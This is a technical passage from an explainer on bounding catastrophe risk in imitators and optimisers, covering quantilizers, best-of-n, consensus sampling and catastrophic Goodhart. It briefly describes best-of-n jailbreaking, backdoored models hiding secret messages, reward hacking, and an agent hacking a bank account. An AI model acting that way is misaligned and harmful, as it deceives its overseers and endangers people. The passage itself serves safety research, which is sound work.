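An order-two Rényi budget gives a better tradeoff. The imitator's average value of $r$ is then at most $e^\varepsilon$, so the probability under the imitator that $r$ exceeds $\gamma$ is at most $e^\varepsilon/\gamma$. The minimum of $\gamma h + e^\varepsilon/\gamma$ over $\gamma$ is $2\sqrt{e^\varepsilon h}$, twice the earlier square-root bound.

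### Quantilizers

Testing can't establish a cap on $r$, because it would have to compare the two actors on courses that neither is likely to follow. A designer can instead build the cap into how a system chooses its output. The system starts from a base policy with distribution $B$, and the design limits how far it can raise the probability of any output above what $B$ gives it. For now, assume the base policy copies the human exactly, so $B(C) = h$.

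Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed one such design, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer uses a utility function, which scores actions, and a fraction $q$ to choose an action as follows.

1. Sort the possible actions from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Go down the list, keeping actions until those kept have a total probability of $q$ under the base policy.
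3. Draw one of the kept actions at random, in proportion to its probability under the base policy.

Each kept action has probability $B(x)/q$, and every other action has probability zero. If the last action would take the total past $q$, the quantilizer keeps only part of its probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most $1/q$. At $q = 1$ the quantilizer is the base policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest score.

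With $q = 0.001$, the ceiling on $m$ is $10^{-6}$. This holds for any utility function, even a badly written one. If the function gives the catastrophe the highest score, the quantilizer reaches the ceiling and causes the catastrophe a thousand times as often as the human would.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same cap scores higher on average. Since no action can have a probability above $B(x)/q$, the best policy gives that much to the highest-scoring actions, in order, until the probabilities sum to one. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) uses her results to explain why a simpler design fails. In that design, an agent subtracts a penalty from the score of each action that is unlikely under the base policy, then takes the action with the highest total. The agent still puts all its probability on one action. If the base policy takes that action once in a million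 times, the ratio of the agent's probability to the base policy's is a million, and the action might cause unforeseen harm.

People have long worried that an agent content with "good enough" might build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI answers that a quantilizer avoids this if such delegation would be bizarre under the base policy. Under the cap, if a human would build a maximiser once in a million runs, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would build one at most once in ten thousand.

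### One decision or many

MIRI lists repeated games among the situations where quantilizers do badly. For example, an assistant might have to choose "on" or "off" for each of 30 settings on a company's computers, where exactly one combination wipes the backups. The human picks each setting at random, so the probability that the human chooses that combination is $2^{-30}$, or about $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$.

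A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ that decides each setting separately at most doubles the probability of any choice, but it can still choose the dangerous value every time and so wipe the backups with probability 1. If it instead scores complete lists of 30 settings with the same $q$, the probability of wiping the backups is at most $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$.

So the cap has to apply to whole courses of behaviour. This is hard when the surroundings respond along the way, because the system must choose among complete plans before it acts, using some prediction of what each would lead to. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilization to sequences of decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. It generalises a version for repeated games that assumes harms arise independently. That assumption excludes cases like the 30 settings, where the choices do damage only in combination.

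A quantilizer for single outputs is easy to build, although *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. The sampler draws 10,000 outputs from the base policy, keeps the ten with the highest scores, and returns one of the ten at random. On average $10{,}000h$ of the draws are catastrophic, and each has at most a one in ten chance of being returned, so $m$ is at most $1{,}000h$.

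### Best-of-n sampling

Language model developers widely use the special case that keeps a single output, called best-of-$n$ sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that draws $n$ independent responses to a prompt from the base model, scores them with a reward function, and returns the one with the highest score. The reward function is usually another model trained to predict human preferences.

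The cap follows from counting. The system can return a catastrophic response only if at least one of the $n$ draws is catastrophic, so

$$m \;\le\; 1 - (1-h)^n \;\le\; nh.$$

The same argument applies to any single response, which gives $r \le n$. A reward function that scores every catastrophic response above every non-catastrophic one attains the first bound exactly. Attackers exploit this to jailbreak a model, sampling it repeatedly and keeping the most harmful answer. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million responses, an attacker who draws a million responses has a 63 percent chance of getting it.

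Researchers usually describe best-of-$n$ by its KL divergence from the base model instead. Beirami and colleagues showed that this divergence is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, a formula that many papers treat as exact. For example, if the base model has two possible responses, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. When every response is very unlikely, as with long texts, the formula is nearly exact for moderate $n$.

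For $n = 1000$ the formula gives 5.9 nats. In the running example, we can conclude from that number alone only that $m$ is at most 0.32, about a one in three chance of catastrophe. If we also know how the sampler works, we can lower the bound to $10^{-6}$.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives matching bounds for many other divergences, so we can apply each kind of guarantee to the same sampler.

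| Divergence of best-of-1000 from the base model | Upper bound | Ceiling on $m$ at $h = 10^{-9}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.992 | 0.99 |
| KL, sampler to base | 5.9 | 0.32 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 6.2 | $7.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Rényi, order 10 | 6.7 | $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Max-divergence | 6.9 | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The KL divergence and the max-divergence differ by only one nat, but the ceilings they place on the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 300,000. A policy's 5.9 nats of KL divergence could all come from making the catastrophe more likely, but for best-of-1000 they come from raising the probability of many good responses by factors of up to a thousand.

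In its proof of the Rényi bound, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces each response's score with its percentile $u$ among responses from the base model. The percentile of the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$, which reaches its cap of $n$ only at $u = 1$. A quantilizer with $q = 1/n$ has the same cap but reaches it across the whole top $1/n$ of responses, so it wins slightly more often against a fresh response from the base model. With $n = 1000$, the quantilizer wins 99.95 percent of the time and best-of-$n$ wins about 99.90 percent.

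Two common shortcuts lose the cap. One is to choose the best of $n$ continuations for each block of text in turn. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL with an $n$ ten times smaller. But the ratios multiply across blocks, so choosing the best of 10 for each of nine blocks allows a ratio of up to a billion. The other shortcut avoids drawing many responses every time by training a new model on the sampler's outputs, as Meta did with Llama 2. The new model only imitates the sampler, so the sampler's cap doesn't automatically apply to it.

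### Consensus sampling

A quantilizer or a best-of-$n$ sampler inherits the flaws of its base policy. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers a developer who has several models and believes that some are safe, but doesn't know which. An unsafe model might hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, or a vulnerability in a long program, and some of these are provably undetectable from the output alone.

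Their sampler uses $k$ models, at least $s$ of which are assumed to be safe, and runs for at most $R$ rounds. In each round it takes these steps.

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output $y$ from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the $k$ models gives to $y$.
3. Divide the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities by the average of all $k$, and accept $y$ with that probability.

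The sampler abstains if it has accepted nothing after $R$ rounds. An output that is likely under only one model has a tiny chance of being accepted, and one that is equally likely under all the models is always accepted.

The proof starts with the chance of drawing $y$ in a round, which is the average of all $k$ models' probabilities for $y$. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the $s$ safe models, whichever they are. Over $R$ rounds, the chance of returning $y$ is at most $R$ times the chance in one round, so the likelihood ratio against the average safe model is at most $R$. The probability of a catastrophic output is then at most $R$ times the average for the safe models, and the bound doesn't require defining "catastrophic" in advance.

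Suppose two of three models cause a catastrophe with probability $10^{-9}$, and the third always produces the same catastrophic output. If we pick a model at random and use its output, we get a catastrophe a third of the time. Consensus sampling with $s = 2$ and five rounds produces a catastrophe with probability at most $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

Kalai and colleagues also show that the unsafe models have little control over the output. One can reproduce the sampler's behaviour by drawing $R$ outputs from the safe models alone and letting the unsafe models influence only which one to return, or whether to abstain. With four rounds, the options are the four outputs and abstaining, so the choice carries at most about 2.3 bits.

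One experiment tested consensus sampling with an image model, Janus-Pro-7B, and 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model, and the third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each picture. A decoder could recover the number from every picture the third source made. Consensus sampling never returned one of those pictures. With only 30 prompts, the 95 percent confidence interval for its failure rate reaches 12 percent, so the theorem is much stronger evidence than the experiment. The third source was also easy to reject, because for each prompt and key it put all its probability on one picture, which the ordinary sources would almost never produce.

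### How often it abstains

The sampler abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$ after $R$ rounds. $Z$ measures how much the models agree, and is computed by averaging the $s$ smallest probabilities the models assign to each output, then summing over all outputs. In the image experiment, the two ordinary sources agreed completely and the third agreed with neither, so $Z$ was about one half. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent for one to four rounds. The observed rates were 37, 23, 10 and 0 percent, all consistent with the prediction given the small sample.

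If a majority of the models are safe and overlap enough, unsafe models cannot make the sampler abstain often. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2 between the safe ones, Kalai and colleagues prove that the sampler abstains with probability at most $0.9^R$ after $R$ rounds, so 44 rounds are enough to bring this below 1 percent. However many rounds are allowed, the factor multiplying the risk is never more than $1/Z$, which here is at most 10. The limit on rounds matters when the models' overlap is unknown.

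Separately trained language models may overlap very little. The overlap can shrink exponentially with output length, since two models expressing the same content will still word it differently. The method therefore works much better for short answers with few acceptable forms, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula, than for essays or long programs.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes the abstention. If all $R$ rounds fail, its sampler goes back to the rejected outputs, takes up to $s$ of those that came closest to acceptance, and returns the one with the most support from the models that rated it highest. Write $\mu$ for the average catastrophe probability of the safe models, and $\rho$ for the chance that this last step returns a catastrophic output. The guarantee becomes

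$$m \;\le\; R\,\mu + (1-Z)^R \rho.$$

The second term is an additive allowance, like $\delta$ in the relaxed form. The paper treats it as negligible because it falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Keeping it below $10^{-6}$ for every $\rho$ takes 132 rounds at $Z = 0.1$ and about 13,800 at $Z = 0.001$.

With few rounds, the allowance can be large. In the three-model example, if the two safe models agree completely and spread their probability over many outputs to which the third gives no probability, the new sampler with two rounds rejects both candidates a quarter of the time. If either candidate came from the third model, the last step then returns it, because the third model gives that output a probability of 1. The chance of catastrophe is 22 percent, compared with at most $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for the sampler that abstains. The paper reports that the new sampler was safer and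 more useful than the original in experiments, at about the same speed, but the new sampler no longer has a pure cap on the ratio.

### Is the cap on the right ratio?

All of these samplers limit how many times more likely an action can be than under a base policy, and we have assumed that the base policy copies the human perfectly. Real base policies are imitators with errors. If the base policy is within 0.01 nats of the human in imitator-to-human KL, it could, as we saw, cause the catastrophe with probability 0.00079. Best-of-1000 sampling from that policy could raise the probability to 0.55 if the reward function scored the catastrophe highest.

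Best-of-1000 is at most 1,000 times as likely as the base policy to take any given action, so a bound on the base policy also bounds the sampler. If the base policy is never more than twice as likely as the human to take an action, best-of-1000 is never more than 2,000 times as likely. If further training makes catastrophes ten times rarer in the base policy, the upper bound on the sampler's catastrophe probability also falls tenfold. Testing the base policy directly is possible in principle, but using such tests to show that best-of-1000's catastrophe probability is below $10^{-6}$ would take about three billion runs without a catastrophe.

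Consensus sampling instead assumes that there are several safe models whose mistakes differ. Kalai and colleagues point out that some jailbreaks work on many models at once, even models from different companies. Against those jailbreaks, the cap is a multiple of a probability that is already high. Consensus sampling works better against a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted in one model, because the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in enough of the others.

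### What the cap costs

A cap on the likelihood ratio limits rare good actions as strictly as rare bad ones. If the base policy would produce an excellent plan with probability $p$, a sampler needs a cap of at least $1/(2p)$ to produce it at least half the time. The upper bound on the probability of catastrophe is then at least $h/(2p)$. In the running example, this is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for a plan that the human would find once in a thousand tries, and 0.0005 for a one-in-a-million plan. The protection depends on how much rarer the catastrophe is than the result we want, so any cap loose enough to let a system go far beyond what humans do gives little protection.

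Carey makes a similar point about quantilizers, which beat plain imitation only where some fairly common actions are much better than the rest. Many useful tasks may be like that. An assistant that reliably did what a skilled administrator does on her best day in a hundred would be valuable, and a cap of 100 is enough to allow it.

A higher cap doesn't always give better results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-$n$ with reward models that approximate what people want. As $n$ grows, the reward model's scores keep rising, but true quality rises and then collapses. The paper gives a method for finding the peak, which requires some measurements of true quality. When $n$ is past the peak, lowering it toward the peak improves both quality and safety.

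*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same kind of failure in models that control robots. As the number of candidates grew, the top-scoring one was more often one that the scoring model had overrated. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates helped. With 75 candidates, the better settings raised the rate of safe task completion by 8 or 9 percentage points from 43.8 percent, but spreading the choice too widely lost most of the gain. Any rule that returns one of 75 draws can make an action at most 75 times as likely as it is in a single draw, and spreading the choice leaves that cap unchanged but makes an overrated catastrophic action less likely to reach it.

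Abstaining can cause harm, although the theorem treats it as safe by definition. That definition is reasonable for a chatbot that declines to draw a picture. But if an assistant abstains while repairing a failing backup, the company could lose its records, and the cap does not limit the probability of a catastrophe caused by inaction.

A better fallback is to hand the decision to the human, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's learner does when its models disagree. If the human then causes the catastrophe with probability $h$, the total probability is at most $R\mu + (1-Z)^R h$. When the safe models are as careful as the human, this is at most $(R+1)h$, which is still a constant multiple of the human's probability. This fallback takes up the human's time, and if the models overlap little, the human would make most of the decisions.

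## When the harm has no upper limit

Every bound so far concerns a single event that either happens or doesn't. Disasters differ in size, though, and a little extra probability matters much more if it goes to the worst of them. To take this into account, give each course of behaviour $x$ a severity $L(x) \ge 0$, and call the average severity the expected harm. If $\mathbb{E}_H$ and $\mathbb{E}_M$ are averages over the human's and the imitator's behaviour, then

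$$\mathbb{E}_M[L] = \sum_x M(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x H(x)\,r(x)\,L(x) = \mathbb{E}_H[r L].$$

So each course contributes $r(x)$ times as much to the imitator's expected harm as it does to the human's.

This helps explain why Cohen and colleagues worry most about large increases in very small probabilities. They argue that humans keep the chance of devastating events well below 1 percent, so the rarer an event is under human control, the worse it might be. Suppose people take enough care that no event adds more than one unit to their expected harm. An event with a 1 percent chance then has a severity of at most 100, and doubling its probability adds at most one unit of expected harm. A one-in-a-billion event could have a severity of a billion, and raising its probability to 1 percent could add ten million units. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier theory on imitation assumed a maximum loss, which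 hides this effect.

For a worked example, suppose every run ends in exactly one of an endless list of disasters, numbered $k = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. The human causes disaster $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$, and its severity is $2^{k/4}$. Half of the human's runs end in disaster 1, which has a severity of only 1.19. Disaster 100 has a severity of 34 million, but the human causes it about once in $10^{30}$ runs. The human's expected harm is

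$$\sum_{k\ge1} 2^{-k}\,2^{k/4} = \sum_{k\ge1} 2^{-3k/4} \approx 1.47.$$

### What each guarantee needs to know about severity

A max-divergence budget of $\varepsilon$ keeps $r$ at or below $e^\varepsilon$ everywhere, so

$$\mathbb{E}_M[L] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_H[L].$$

This holds for any severity function, including one that nobody has written down. With a budget of 0.01, the ceiling in the example is 1.48. For looser caps, the true worst case can be far below the value this formula gives. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) identifies the worst distribution under a cap of $K$, the one a quantilizer would produce if it scored outcomes by severity. Its expected harm is therefore the human's average harm over the worst $1/K$ of runs, which risk managers call conditional value at risk. For $K = 1000$, this is 8.2 in the example, while the formula gives 1,467.

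For a Rényi budget of order two, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the ratio from the severity:

$$\mathbb{E}_H[rL] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_H[r^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_H[L^2]} \le e^{\varepsilon/2}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_H[L^2]}.$$

The second moment, $\mathbb{E}_H[L^2]$, is about 2.41 in the example, so the imitator's expected harm is at most $1.55\,e^{\varepsilon/2}$. That is 1.56 for a budget of 0.01. (The exact ceiling, from the covariance argument used earlier for single events, is 1.52.)

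Order two is not always high enough. If severity grew as $2^{k/2}$ instead, the human's expected harm would be 2.41, but the second moment of the harm would be infinite, so an order-two budget would not limit the imitator's expected harm. In general, a limit from an order-$\alpha$ budget requires the human's average of $L^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ to be finite. In the original example, any order above 4/3 is enough.

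Under total variation, the extra probability $\delta$ might all go to the worst outcome. If severity has a maximum $B$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_M[L] \le \mathbb{E}_H[L] + \delta B.$$

If the harm has no maximum, the imitator's expected harm has no bound. An imitator that copies the human in 99 percent of runs and causes disaster 100 in the rest has an expected harm of about 336,000, and choosing a later disaster can make the expected harm arbitrarily large.

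### KL and the Donsker–Varadhan inequality

The bound for imitator-to-human KL is less obvious. Take any function $g$ of the course of behaviour, and define a new distribution by multiplying the human's probabilities by $e^g$ and rescaling:

$$T(x) = \frac{H(x)\,e^{g(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_H[e^g].$$

The KL divergence from $M$ to $T$ cannot be negative. Writing it out gives

$$0 \le \mathrm{KL}(M\|T) = \mathrm{KL}(M\|H) - \mathbb{E}_M[g] + \log Z.$$

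Setting $g = \lambda L$ for a positive number $\lambda$ and rearranging, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_M[L] \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon + \log \mathbb{E}_H[e^{\lambda L}]}{\lambda}.$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, and we can choose the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest ceiling. The earlier result for single events is a special case. If $L$ is 1 when the catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, then with $h = 10^{-9}$, a budget of 0.01 and $\lambda = 13.6$, the ceiling is again 0.00079.

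The inequality is useful only if $\mathbb{E}_H[e^{\lambda L}]$ is finite for some positive $\lambda$, so the probability of a severity above $x$ must fall at least exponentially fast as $x$ grows. If the severity of disaster $k$ were $k$, this condition would hold. The human's expected harm would be 2, and a budget of 0.01 would keep the imitator's expected harm below about 2.21.

With severity $2^{k/4}$, the exponential average is infinite for every positive $\lambda$, and no KL budget limits the expected harm. Suppose an imitator causes disaster $k$ with some extra probability $p$ and otherwise behaves as the human does. Its KL divergence is at most $p\,k\log 2$, so a budget of 0.01 allows $p = 0.0144/k$. As $k$ grows, severity rises exponentially while this probability falls only as $1/k$, so the expected harm grows without limit.

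| Disaster $k$ | Severity | Extra probability, $p$ | Imitator's expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,024 | 0.00036 | 1.8 |
| 60 | 32,768 | 0.00024 | 9.3 |
| 80 | 1.05 million | 0.00018 | 191 |
| 100 | 33.6 million | 0.00014 | 4,842 |

The expected harm can be infinite, as in Blanchet and Murthy's power-law case. Suppose the imitator picks a disaster in 6 runs out of 1,000, choosing disaster $k$ with probability proportional to $2^{-k/4}$. Every disaster on the list then adds the same amount to the expected harm, so the total is infinite, yet the KL divergence is below 0.01. Kruse and colleagues prove that the expected harm can be infinite under every KL budget, however small, in the standard families of distributions whose tails are heavier than exponential.

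### Catastrophic Goodhart

The same mathematics applies to rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model of human preferences, with a KL penalty that keeps the language model close to the base policy. The reward model always has some error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked whether the KL penalty protects against this error. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is what people really want and $X$ is the error.

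Their main theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the base policy's probability $p_t$ of a reward above $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. For any target reward and any KL budget above zero, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To construct it, they raise the total probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. This raises the average reward by roughly $c$ or more, and the KL cost is at most about

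$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{p_t}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/p_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ grows. A language model can produce such a distribution one token at a time, provided the reward depends only on the finished text.

If $V$ itself is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps the average of $V$ close to its average under the base policy. The trained policy then earns an enormous reward but is no more useful than before training. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

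The result is much better when the tails are light, because a KL budget then limits the average reward, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the budget does. If the error is also independent of $V$, and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the average of $V$ arbitrarily large.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

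Because sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored only 2.24 and was very improbable under Llama. A policy using it 1 percent of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. These results are reassuring about those models, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. More recently, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* also reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so its experiments added heavy tails artificially.

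Rewards tied to the outside world may be different. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post from the same project as Kwa and colleagues' paper, gives the example of an agent trained to maximise its expected wealth. Its best policy might include a tiny chance of hacking its bank account or causing hyperinflation, which would make its nominal wealth astronomical. Most of the time, the agent would act just like the base policy.

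None of this shows that training will produce these policies. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, and that under an ordinary KL penalty the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow. They are more concerned about training that holds KL at a fixed target. A policy can then raise its reward without increasing the KL by making its exploits more extreme, while making them rarer or lowering the quality of its ordinary answers.

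### Objections and later results

Commenters on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the first post in the series that became the paper, objected to the assumption that error is independent of utility. One gave the example of smiles, which ordinarily indicate happy people but would indicate nothing in a world full of smiling mannequins. The theorem about heavy tails doesn't use independence, so the objection mostly weakens the reassuring result about light tails. Kwa and colleagues give their own counterexample. Suppose $V$ follows a standard bell curve, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between $-1$ and 1, and is zero otherwise. The reward is perfectly accurate for the best outcomes, but as we select for higher reward, the average $V$ approaches only 1, because an extremely high reward almost always comes from an error. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the calculation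 gives 1.) If the error had the same spread at every value of $V$, the average would grow without limit.

Another commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", since being no better off than before training is hardly a catastrophe. The authors replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, and that under independence utility can't fall below its starting point. That is a fair defence of the term, but unlimited harm is a worse case. If $V = -L$ and $L$ is heavy-tailed, a KL budget no longer keeps $V$ near its starting value. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* acknowledges that average utility could then go to minus infinity.

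In a later note on the first post, one of its authors wrote that "chi-squared divergence works where KL divergence doesn't", citing Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*. Suppose the reward used in training has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

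$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ compares how often the two policies visit each combination of situation and action. With a correlation of 0.8 and $\chi^2 = 0.01$, the true reward must improve whenever the measured reward rises by more than 0.06 standard deviations. Like the order-two bound on harm, this result requires a finite variance.

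Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model and used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward. Without any penalty, the language model's score on this measure fell from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best KL penalty it rose to 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread among the KL runs. The experiment shows that some penalty is essential, but gives only weak evidence about which divergence is better. It also doesn't test rare disasters, where theory predicts the largest difference between the two.

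*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* explains this difference by comparing the best policies under each kind of budget. Under a KL budget, the best policy multiplies the base policy's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward. Under an order-two budget, it multiplies them by how far the reward exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to anything below that threshold. Making an already extreme reward ten times larger therefore increases this multiplier only about tenfold.

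### If harm has a very high limit

No real harm is infinite, so total variation and KL do limit expected harm, but the limits are too high to be useful when the maximum severity is very large. Suppose the list of disasters stops at number 131, whose severity is 7.2 billion, a little under the number of people alive. With a divergence bound of 0.01, total variation then allows an expected harm of about 72 million, and KL allows at least 800,000. The order-two bound still limits it to about 1.5.

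Developers can limit rewards more easily, by clipping them to a fixed range. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can backfire when the true stakes are heavy-tailed, since a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards has no reason to avoid huge losses. Clipping severity in a safety calculation has the same flaw, because it treats a disaster above the limit as no worse than one at the limit.

The remaining difficulty is justifying a bound of finite order. Kruse and colleagues show that such a bound restricts the shape of the tail as well as the size of the error. For example, if the human's harms follow a lognormal distribution, an imitator whose harms follow a power law violates every finite bound of order above 1. But limited data rarely show which kind of tail is correct, so assuming the bound may rule out the error that matters without evidence that it is absent.

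They propose divergences between KL and the Rényi family. For one lognormal distribution, the cost of a large ratio $r$, per unit of the imitator's probability, grows like

$$e^{\theta\sqrt{\log r}}, \qquad \theta > 1.$$

This grows faster than the logarithm in KL but slower than any power of $r$. If the average of $L^\theta$ is finite, a bound on this divergence keeps the worst-case expected harm finite while still allowing power-law tails. To use it, one must choose $\theta$, which means deciding in advance how heavy the imitator's tail could be.

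## What imitation training bounds, and what an optimiser built on it inherits

Training an imitator on recordings of a human bounds some divergences between them but not others, so a developer can't choose freely which divergence to bound. The bounds that training provides allow the imitator's probability of a rare action to exceed the human's by an additive margin. This margin matters more once the developer builds an optimiser on top of the imitator, because the optimiser can search for the actions that the margin permits.

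### What the prediction loss controls

Language models, and most imitators that learn from recordings, minimise cross-entropy, also called log loss. Averaged over the human's behaviour, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\sum_x H(x)\log\frac{1}{M(x)} \;=\; \sum_x H(x)\log\frac{1}{H(x)} \;+\; \mathrm{KL}(H\|M).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the human's behaviour, which training can't change. Lowering the loss therefore lowers the human-to-imitator KL. As we saw, if that KL is at most $\varepsilon$, $m$ can still be as large as $1-e^{-\varepsilon}$, or nearly $\varepsilon$, however careful the human is.

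We can't calculate $\varepsilon$ from the loss either. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, point out that the KL depends on the human's unknown exact probabilities, so the measured loss gives only an upper bound on the KL. An imitator that causes the catastrophe once in a thousand runs, and otherwise matches the human, has a loss only 0.001 nats higher than a perfect copy, while the total loss on a long transcript may be hundreds of nats.

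With limited data, training may not even make this KL finite. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coin that rarely lands heads. If the data contain only tails, the best-fitting model assigns heads zero probability, and the KL from the true coin to the model is infinite. The same error is harmless when the rare event is a catastrophe. If an imitator trained on a million safe runs assigns the catastrophe zero probability, the KL from the human to the imitator is infinite, but the imitator is safer than the human.

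Chen and colleagues therefore study a different quantity, the coverage profile, which is the probability that the human follows a course that is at least $N$ times less likely under the imitator than under the human. They prove that this probability is at most $\mathrm{KL}(H\|M)/(\log N - 1)$ for $N$ above $e$, and that ordinary training often makes it small even when the KL is large. When it is small, best-of-$N$ sampling can find the good responses the human would give.

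The coverage profile only limits how much less likely the imitator makes a response than the human does. It doesn't limit how much more likely the imitator makes a catastrophe, which is what matters for safety. Suppose an imitator causes the catastrophe in 99.8 percent of runs and otherwise acts as the human would. It makes each of the human's ordinary courses of action 500 times less likely, so its coverage profile at $N = 1000$ is zero, the best possible score. That score is reasonable for the profile's purpose, since a sampler that drew 1,000 responses and could recognise a good one would find one 86 percent of the time.

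### A guarantee from demonstrations

The best-known guarantee for ordinary imitation training uses Hellinger distance. Foster and colleagues consider a learner that has $n$ independent recordings of the human doing the whole task, and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies. It picks the candidate with the lowest log loss. If the human's own policy is in $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\beta$,

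$$d^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{n}\log\frac{|\Pi|}{\beta},$$

where $d^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance over whole courses of behaviour.

The proof starts from the average of $\sqrt{M(x)/H(x)}$ over the human's behaviour, which is $1 - d^2/2$ for any candidate $M$. Over $n$ independent recordings, the product of these square roots therefore averages $(1-d^2/2)^n$, which is at most $e^{-nd^2/2}$. Training selects $M$ over the human's policy only if $M$ makes the recordings at least as probable, which means the product is at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the product is at least 1 is at most $e^{-nd^2/2}$. Summing these probabilities over all candidates further from the human's policy than the bound gives at most $\beta$.

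Foster and colleagues explain that Hellinger distance is more natural here than KL because the log loss has no upper limit. In the example of the coin that never showed heads, leaving out one tiny probability makes the KL infinite but hardly changes $d^2$.

For a catastrophe the human almost never causes, the guarantee gives $m \le (\sqrt{h}+d)^2$, which is about $d^2$. Suppose it takes a million bits to specify a candidate, there are a hundred million recordings, and $\beta$ is one in a million. Then $d^2$ is at most 0.014, so $m$ is at most about 0.014. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, so reaching $10^{-6}$ would take about 14,000 times as many recordings. $\beta$ would also have to shrink, because nothing bounds $m$ when the guarantee fails.

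If the human's policy is also a candidate, training would never select over it a candidate that matches the human exactly except for an occasional catastrophe. In the earlier example, 10,000 safe recordings lowered the log-likelihood of a candidate with a catastrophe probability of 0.001 by ten nats. However, a candidate that also happens to match chance features of those recordings, such as a run of unusual word choices, can make up the ten nats. The probability of this is at most $e^{-10}$ for any one candidate, but a million-bit class contains so many candidates that some may do it.

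Foster and colleagues state their main results in terms of reward. If the reward is 1 when no catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, their bound for a human who acts randomly limits $m - h$ to about $d\sqrt{6h}$ plus a multiple of $d^2$ that includes a logarithmic factor. This has the same form as the direct bound, $2d\sqrt{h} + d^2$. Foster and colleagues also prove that no learner can beat the $1/n$ rate in every case, even with only two candidate policies and a human who answers questions while the learner acts.

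In their experiments, a simulated walking robot and an Atari game-player fell short of the average reward of the experts they imitated by an amount that did not grow with the length of the task, which supports the theory's claim about length. But you can't tell from the average reward whether a one-in-a-billion event has become a one-in-a-thousand event.

### When the assumptions fail

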